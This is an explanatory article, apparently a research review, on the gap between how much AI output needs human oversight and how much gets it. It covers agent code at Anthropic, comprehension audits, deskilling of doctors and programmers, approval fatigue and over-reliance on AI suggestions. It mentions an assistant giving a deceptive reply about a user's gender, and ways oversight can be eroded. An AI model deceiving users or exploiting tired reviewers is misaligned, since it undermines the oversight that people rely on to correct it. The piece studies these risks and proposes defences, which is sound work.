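This is encouraging evidence of the agents' skill but weaker evidence about oversight. Engineers remove faulty code only after somebody notices the fault, so a company that stopped reading its code might see fewer deletions. Even if the fault rate stays the same, more code means more faults, as with the refund agent that sent five times as many changes.

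### Is Anthropic unusual?

Anthropic released only aggregate figures, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results. Bot Mutiny describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, with a stock market listing expected as soon as November. The productivity figures deserve the most suspicion, because Anthropic sells the agents in the study and good results help advertise them. The finding that staff can't read what the agents produce is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering.

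Anthropic's employees are also unusual users. One described constant pressure to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, and most companies aren't like that yet.

Open-source software provides a check from outside Anthropic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed code changes from 224 organisations with public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor who showed signs of using AI roughly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes fell to 36% of the original rate for all changes. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1, so each contributor's code received roughly as many comments as before, spread over three times as many lines. This calculation is approximate because the two figures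 cover slightly different sets of changes, but it suggests that the supply of human attention stayed roughly fixed.

Comments are only a rough guide to attention, since cleaner code needs fewer. But the rate also fell to 46% for changes with no detected AI use, which suggests that reviewers had too much to review in general. Among accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, fewer than 30% of changes received any formal human review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

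### Demand, capacity and what actually gets checked

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between oversight *demand* and *achieved* oversight. They also define oversight *capacity* as the oversight an organisation could achieve with its expertise, staff time and tools.

For example, suppose agents send the refund team 400 changes a month and a careful review takes half an hour. Demand is 200 hours, and the team's capacity is the 60 hours it can spare. If a deadline cuts review to 40 hours, achieved oversight is 40 hours and the gap is 160. The team's manager could close 20 hours of the gap by protecting review time. Closing the other 140 would require more reviewers, better tools or less code.

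Anthropic's workforce figures show demand rising quickly and suggest that capacity is short, but they don't measure how much oversight the company achieves. To measure that, Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output. They also suggest grouping past AI output by how much human review it received and counting the defects in each group.

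Anthropic has started to publish its own figures, and one of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is how well people and systems oversee its agents' actions. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the published measures shows whether staff understand the work. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and then approves the result, perhaps without understanding it.

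The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's argument that manual approval of every agent action creates friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells agents, but the argument holds whenever people approve things they haven't had time to read. It is more useful to ask what they should read than whether they should approve more.

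Suppose 80 of the refund team's 400 changes affect payments, and 12 of those 80 are faulty, costing $5,000 each. Of the other 320 changes, 8 are faulty, costing $500 each. A careful half-hour review catches 75% of faults, and a nine-minute skim catches 20%. The team could spend its 60 hours of review time in several ways.

| What the team reads | Faults caught, out of 20 | Losses prevented, out of $64,000 |
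|---|---|---|
| All 400 changes, skimmed | 4 | $12,800 |
| A random 120, carefully | 4.5 | $14,400 |
| All 80 payment changes and a random 40 others, carefully | 9.8 | $45,400 |

Ranking changes by risk triples the benefit without any extra hours, but it depends on knowing which changes are risky. If an agent does the ranking and wrongly puts half of the costly faults in the low-risk pile, the losses prevented fall to about $25,700, which is still better than a purely random sample would achieve. The 40 random checks of low-risk changes might reveal the error, but slowly. They would typically catch one fault a month whether or not the ranking was wrong. Over a year, they would catch about 16 faults instead of the 9 expected with a correct ranking, which should make the team suspicious.

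Risk-ranking is also a one-off gain. Commits that grow fivefold in six months double about every 2.6 months. If the refund team's changes grew that fast, the payment changes alone would take up all 60 hours within seven weeks.

Random sampling works better for estimating the fault rate than for finding individual faults. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many changes the team reads and hardly at all on how many exist, so reading 120 changes reveals about as much about the fault rate among 40,000 as among 4,000. The team would miss nearly all the individual faults, but it could see that the rate had risen and stop the agents.

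### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues apply sampling to the overseers themselves. In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts pick a piece of research and question the people who directed it and accepted the results, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The piece might be a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. Those questioned have to answer for all of it, which may include hundreds of agent runs.

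The meeting comes at short notice and lasts about 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behaviour, and the reasons for their choices, but good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole industry understands that poorly. For each important question, at least one person in the group must have an adequate answer.

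Auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing smaller gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the staff show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the team loses its right to release anything and the company must withdraw affected releases. The staff themselves face no punishment, so they have less reason to bluff.

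This is a stronger response than a dashboard because once a company's staff stopped following its agents' work, the company could no longer get unlimited benefit from those agents. In the growth models, that would be negative feedback, provided the company kept to the rules.

If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

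With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a failure rate of 10%, it takes 22 audits to have a 90% chance and 44 to have a 99% chance. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, they would find failures in 5% of audits when the true rate was 10%, and would need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance.

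Staff could try to cram before the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, and the auditors look for evidence that staff understood the work when they approved it. Captured auditors are a more serious threat. An outside auditor who depends on an AI company for income or continued access has a reason not to fail it, and there are few such companies to work for. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Legal requirements would also reduce the competitive pressure not to pause a release.

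An audit can also miss a dangerous mistake even when it works as designed. Errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team that understands its work thoroughly but has drawn the wrong conclusion can pass. A team might also explain its refund system well without having noticed a subtle bug in it.

No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is little time for a company of Anthropic's size. If the pilot found no gaps, though, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the audits didn't work.

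The auditors would have a volume gap too, because they have to understand the work well enough to question the people who did it. The pilot allows about 45 auditor hours per audit. At the reading speed in Anthropic's study, that is enough to read about a tenth of what one engineer's agents write in a week. Auditors also need to be as expert as the people they examine, and such experts may become rarer if companies hire fewer beginners. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025.

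## Doctors and programmers who work with AI

Anyone who audits an expert's work has to be an expert too, and experts need practice. If AI takes over the work that provided that practice, overseers may get worse at their jobs, which would widen the gap.

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about factories and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so taking over requires more skill than normal running. But after years of only watching, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced, because he has lost the fine timing of manual control and forgotten much of what he knew about the process.

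Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject.

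Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the skills of those working in 1983, who had learned by running plants by hand. The new automated systems were "riding on their skills". She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to step in. Her argument doesn't predict how much skill an experienced professional loses, or how quickly.

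### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The same doctors then worked with AI on some days and without it on others, depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The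 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%. A trial run only in those later months would have shown a gain of about three points from AI, even though the assisted doctors were finding no more than they had found alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same effect exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier randomised trials.

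The Polish study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier and more tired doctors might also find fewer adenomas. He doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

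The patients changed as well. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but its median age was three years lower. Patients aged 60 and over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma compared with those under 60. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, which may not have removed its whole effect. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after a few months of unusually high rates. Reassuringly, the doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

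Later studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

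| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' gain in the last column almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, because those with low detection rates did few of the final examinations. There was no clear sign that this group had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI. For the experienced group, the confidence interval rules out a loss as large as the Polish one, but not a fall from 28% to about 23%.

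Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on a tool that didn't help them. The Norwegian measure could also miss a loss that affected only very small growths.

A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison with Poland, because it installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in unaided detection there over three years, and the doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. Three years of ordinary learning could hide a small loss, but probably not a sudden drop of a fifth. Together, the three studies make a lasting collapse of skill unlikely. It is still plausible that doctors search less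 carefully on days without AI because they have got used to waiting for it to mark things. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

### When the team improves and the doctor doesn't

A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if doctors find more cancer with AI, as they do in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists'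 reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026).

Those results are for radiologists and AI working together, so they don't measure how well the same radiologists would now read scans alone. The lighter workload clearly benefits the hospital, but it also gives radiologists less practice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the radiologists' unaided detection fell by the same proportion as in the Polish study, from 73.8% to about 58%. The AI would have to be unavailable for 30% of screenings before average detection dropped below its old level. Few hospitals would tolerate that much downtime, so patients would still be better off on average. But during a week-long outage, a hospital would miss 42% of cancers instead of 26%.

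An AI that is wrong can be more dangerous than one that is unavailable, because nobody knows to take over. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person notices a bad output and overrides it. In synergy, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone, as early freestyle chess teams seemed to. A team's good results don't guarantee that its human members could manage a handover, or that they would notice if a software update made the AI less accurate. A radiologist who is out of practice may also disagree with the AI less often, and the hospital could mistake this for a sign that the AI has improved.

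Some doctors object to the word "deskilling". In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading, and they want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. That seems right, but in the Polish data, detection with AI was no higher than before, so any reallocation had not yet produced a visible benefit. In reply, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

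### Learning to program with AI

People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 mostly junior software developers. All knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and the researchers randomly gave half an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everybody then took a quiz without AI.

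According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the quiz focused on the skills people need to oversee AI-written code: finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest difference was on the debugging questions. Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this wasn't statistically significant.

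The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
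| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the other twelve averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. Participants who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny, and because participants chose how to use the AI, the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

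The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so the advantage of those without AI might soon have faded. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested students at the end of a session and again 48 hours later. The 29 students with AI wrote better programs than the 26 without it, but remembered less about their code in the first test. The difference was the same in the second test, so the students with AI had learned less to begin with but didn't forget any faster. Twelve of them couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with one of the students without AI.

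Coding agents may have a similar effect. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents let students finish programming tasks without understanding the code. Outside programming, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Once the AI was taken away, people who had used it did worse and gave up more often than those who had not.

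Not every trial has found this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam. In another trial, neither unrestricted nor guided access to AI made a detectable difference. An AI's explanations give students more to learn from, but students lose practice when it does the exercises for them. If the engineer who reviews refund code only approves it and her agents write all of it, her situation is closer to that of the students who lose practice.

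### Where the next experts will come from

Beginners also need someone to hire them. The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of its whole technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff grew in proportion, it now has about twice as many junior technical employees as before. So far Anthropic has added experienced people much faster than beginners, but it hasn't necessarily trained fewer beginners.

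The pattern would do more harm in companies that aren't growing. A profession might have 1,000 experienced reviewers and lose 40 each year, replacing them with 40 people who began training five years earlier. If the intake of beginners also fell by two-thirds, to about 13 a year, the number of experienced reviewers would hold steady for five years and then drop by 27 a year, to 730 after ten years of decline. Restoring the old intake at that point would have no effect for another five years. An employer that hires only experienced people saves money immediately, while the shortage comes later and affects the whole profession.

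Ordinary output makes it hard to tell whether the remaining beginners are learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people consistently did worse later without AI than their performance with it suggested. Managers would have the same problem if they judged junior engineers by the code they submit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that, across the whole economy, companies' usage data record people applying skills they already have but give little evidence of whether anyone is acquiring new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

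*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite contests that ban AI. Qualifying for these contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising. This is a correlation among unusually keen programmers, but it suggests that employers could learn something about their staff's skills by testing them without AI.

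Some evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors and used existing records, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

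### Approval fatigue

Overseers who have kept their skills can still fail to use them. Coding agents often stop to ask permission, and after enough harmless requests people begin to approve them without reading, which is called *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identify it as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

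Approving more isn't always a sign of fatigue. The same document cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may have learned which actions matter, but confirming that would require knowing whether they interrupt at the right moments.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up approval fatigue and loss of skill in the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". It also describes how the damage could feed back into the AI, because companies train models partly on human approval. If a tired reviewer accepts whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. The gap would then compound, since worse oversight would produce systems that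 are harder to oversee. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential risk and doesn't measure it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them, which demands more sustained attention. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again. Both points are fair, but the slogan is still too strong, because the Norwegian and Japanese doctors kept their unaided skill.

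### Which remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, most of them from earlier research on automation. Two of their proposals are new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Their paper doesn't test any of the remedies, and other researchers have tested only a few in conditions close to real oversight.

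**Unaided practice and rotation.** Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The colonoscopy studies come close to testing this by accident. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, and their unaided detection apparently fell anyway. The Japanese doctors alternated in a similar way, and their unaided detection didn't fall. Switching the AI off regularly may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

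Doctors who work with AI may lack the feedback they need to stay skilled. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only when people use it and find out how well it worked. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out. A hospital could run the AI on a recording of the procedure afterwards and show her what she missed, much as Go professionals review their games with a program. None of the colonoscopy studies tried this.

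Another remedy is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. The engineer might write down what she thinks is wrong with a change before opening the agent's review. This gives her practice, makes the AI's answer less likely to sway her, and leaves a running record of how good her unaided judgement is. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite behavioural research suggesting that making people think for themselves might improve how they use AI. It is unknown whether the habit preserves skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so people may skip the step unless the software requires it.

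The coding trial suggests teaching people to ask AI for explanations. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised trial in an introductory programming course, where brief instruction improved students' prompts for learning. This is promising, but overseers need the knowledge that better prompts are meant to produce.

Enforced breaks and shared shifts should help with fatigue, but they can't teach a reviewer something she never learned. Planted errors can help distinguish fatigue from a lack of knowledge. If the engineer catches most of them in the morning but few in the late afternoon, she probably needs rest, but if she misses them even when fresh, she needs training. Suppose she normally catches 75%. She would have about a 1.4% chance of catching ten or fewer out of 20 through bad luck alone, so a month with that result would be a good reason to act.

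Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling the engineer afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that problem.

All of these remedies take time from the work that AI was supposed to speed up. Half a day of unaided practice a week would use a tenth of the engineer's working hours while her review queue kept growing. Managers will find this practice easy to postpone, especially since the team's results may look better than ever.

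## People checking AI answers with AI help

Good results can hide poor checking from the first day a team uses an AI assistant, long before anyone loses a skill. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Each question got nine judgments, three from people working alone and three from people using each of two kinds of AI help.

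The questions come from eight datasets. Many resemble decisions an overseer might face, such as whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive, or whether an agent did anything suspicious while handling somebody's email. Others cover factual research, cultural knowledge, logic puzzles, bias, and which of two replies a user preferred. The raters were members of the public, recruited online and paid $15 for about an hour.

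### What a person can add

A person and an AI system working together can outperform either one alone, as in early freestyle chess, only if they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measure this by comparing the AI's answers with the most common answer from a committee of three raters. The *opportunity* is the share of questions that only the committee gets right, and the *risk* is the share that only the AI gets right. These are the results for unassisted committees and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

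| | Committee right | Committee wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% (risk) | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% (opportunity) | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

A method that chooses between the two answers can score at most 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, by picking the right answer whenever either side has it.

If the committees' mistakes were unrelated to Sonnet's, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's errors, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. The real opportunity is much lower because questions that are hard for Sonnet tend to be hard for people too. A second AI model would add less than people do. On the questions reserved for final testing, a perfect referee choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9%, compared with 78% or 79% for either model paired with people. The most accurate checker isn't necessarily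 the most useful, since the committees were less accurate than Gemini overall but corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

People performed best in the household robot case. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have accepted, and would have accepted only two that Sonnet correctly refused.

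*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) measures complementarity differently, by counting how often people switch from a wrong answer on their own to a right one with AI help. This happened most on physics questions. The count is a sensible measure of what people gain from AI, but it doesn't show whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

For one kind of help, Sonnet produced its three most likely answers, with a short argument for each. The rater saw them in random order and was not shown Sonnet's confidence in them.

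The other kind divided the question into subtasks. Gemini answered the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then split any unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. This resembles iterated amplification, except that the AI decides how to split the question.

Overall accuracy barely changed. Committees scored 62.5% alone, 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list, and on the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. The table converts these percentages into right answers per 1,000 questions.

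| | Questions | Right without help | Right with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List of answers** | | | | |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |
| **Subtasks** | | | | |
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 | +72 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

Reviewers improved on questions where the AI was already right, which adds little to oversight, but got worse at catching its mistakes, which is the reason for having a human check. With the list, the perfect referee's ceiling drops from 78.0% to 72.4%. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the subtasks had helped its reviewers, even though the reviewers were catching about 40% fewer of the AI's errors.

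This is *over-reliance*, which means following a wrong AI suggestion when one would have done better alone. It also affected safety decisions. Unassisted committees let through about 10 of every 100 detailed but unsafe robot plans, compared with 19 for committees with the list and 15 for committees with subtasks.

Offering raters alternative answers didn't prevent over-reliance. When Sonnet's top answer to a deception question was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters chose the right one only 11% of the time, worse than picking at random. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked highest, so its arguments for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive.

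In one conversation, an AI assistant told a user that their demographic was statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which assumes the user is male. When the user asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about that. The reference answer is that the assistant's reply was deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's list included an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the list accepted that argument.

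Subtasks often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of them itself. The subtasks could also lead people away from a right answer. In a puzzle about birth years, Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director by itself, but three raters who worked through its subtasks each gave a different wrong name.

#### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate online studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so they describe the comparisons as observational. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, so a few unusually careful people could have changed that group's results.

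Neither assistant could search the web, although the models used for comparison could on the factual and cultural questions. The lack of web search probably explains part of the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual research with the list. Some reference answers are also debatable, particularly for user preferences, because raters didn't see the earlier conversation.

These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but over-reliance is still the most likely explanation. With two models and two kinds of help, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong. A difference in the raters' general ability would have moved accuracy in the same direction whether the AI was right or wrong.

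### Choosing between the human and the AI

Another approach, called *routing*, is to collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and have software choose between them. A simple router might use the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence is low. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI. Even though they credited each combination with the routing rule that did best on the test questions, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

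Some combinations did help. Across all the test questions, routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Perfect routing would have scored 79.1%, so the router gained about one of the twelve points available.

A router needs to detect when the AI is wrong, and the AI's stated confidence is a poor guide. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because on 39 unsafe robot tasks that the committees got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times.

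Sometimes an overseer doesn't need to know who is right. If the robot refused whenever either the committee or Sonnet objected, it would refuse all 50 of the unsafe tasks on which they disagreed, but it would also make 16 needless refusals. Following Sonnet alone would let 48 of the 50 through. Refusing when either objects works when stopping does little harm, but less well in a court or a hospital, where a needless refusal can also hurt somebody.

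### Two studies in which help worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence.

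The fact-checker was 87.7% accurate, and committees of unassisted people were 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the committees were more accurate, scoring 71.3% to the fact-checker's 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output people should see. On those difficult sentences, individuals scored 69.3% without help and 73.3% with only the search results and quotations. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, though the second difference could be chance. Also showing the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Leaving out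 the reasoning and verdict therefore preserved most of people's corrections of the fact-checker's errors.

In a larger follow-up, committees with the quotations brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the follow-up ran later and drew on the same pool of raters. In a later round, unassisted individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. A company would have to keep retesting its tools as its reviewers improved, even if the AI never changed.

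The other favourable result comes from law. When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant the debt collector a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

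They built an assistant that gives a verdict on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations highlighted in the original files. Then they trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time. The biggest improvements were on requirements that meant searching through many pages, such as finding the date of the debtor's last payment.

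Across the study's seven requirements, students averaged 88.4% alone, the assistant 92.7% alone, and students with the assistant 93.7%. Accepting every recommendation would have given students about four-fifths of their 5.3-point gain. Their one-point lead over the assistant alone is encouraging but not statistically significant. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had caught.

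The number of defects the students found matters more for oversight. In total across the requirements, unassisted students caught 67 of 89 defects and assisted students caught 75. Six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of defect.

### Why help worked in some studies and not others

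In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of dividing questions into subtasks depended heavily on the type of task. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science. On deception questions, every answer was wrong. The AI had based the subtasks on the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and included none for checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. These figures come from small samples, with only 122 test questions across all the datasets. Shi and colleagues later had their AI explain how each subtask related to the purpose of the check. Committees with subtasks then scored 48% on one set of deception questions, about the same as without help.

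| Study | Help | People alone | AI alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Three candidate answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, mostly pre-filled | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, least confident questions | Two candidate answers | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations, on uncertain sentences only | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% (combined with AI) |
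| Worledge and colleagues | Verdict with quotations from the file | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

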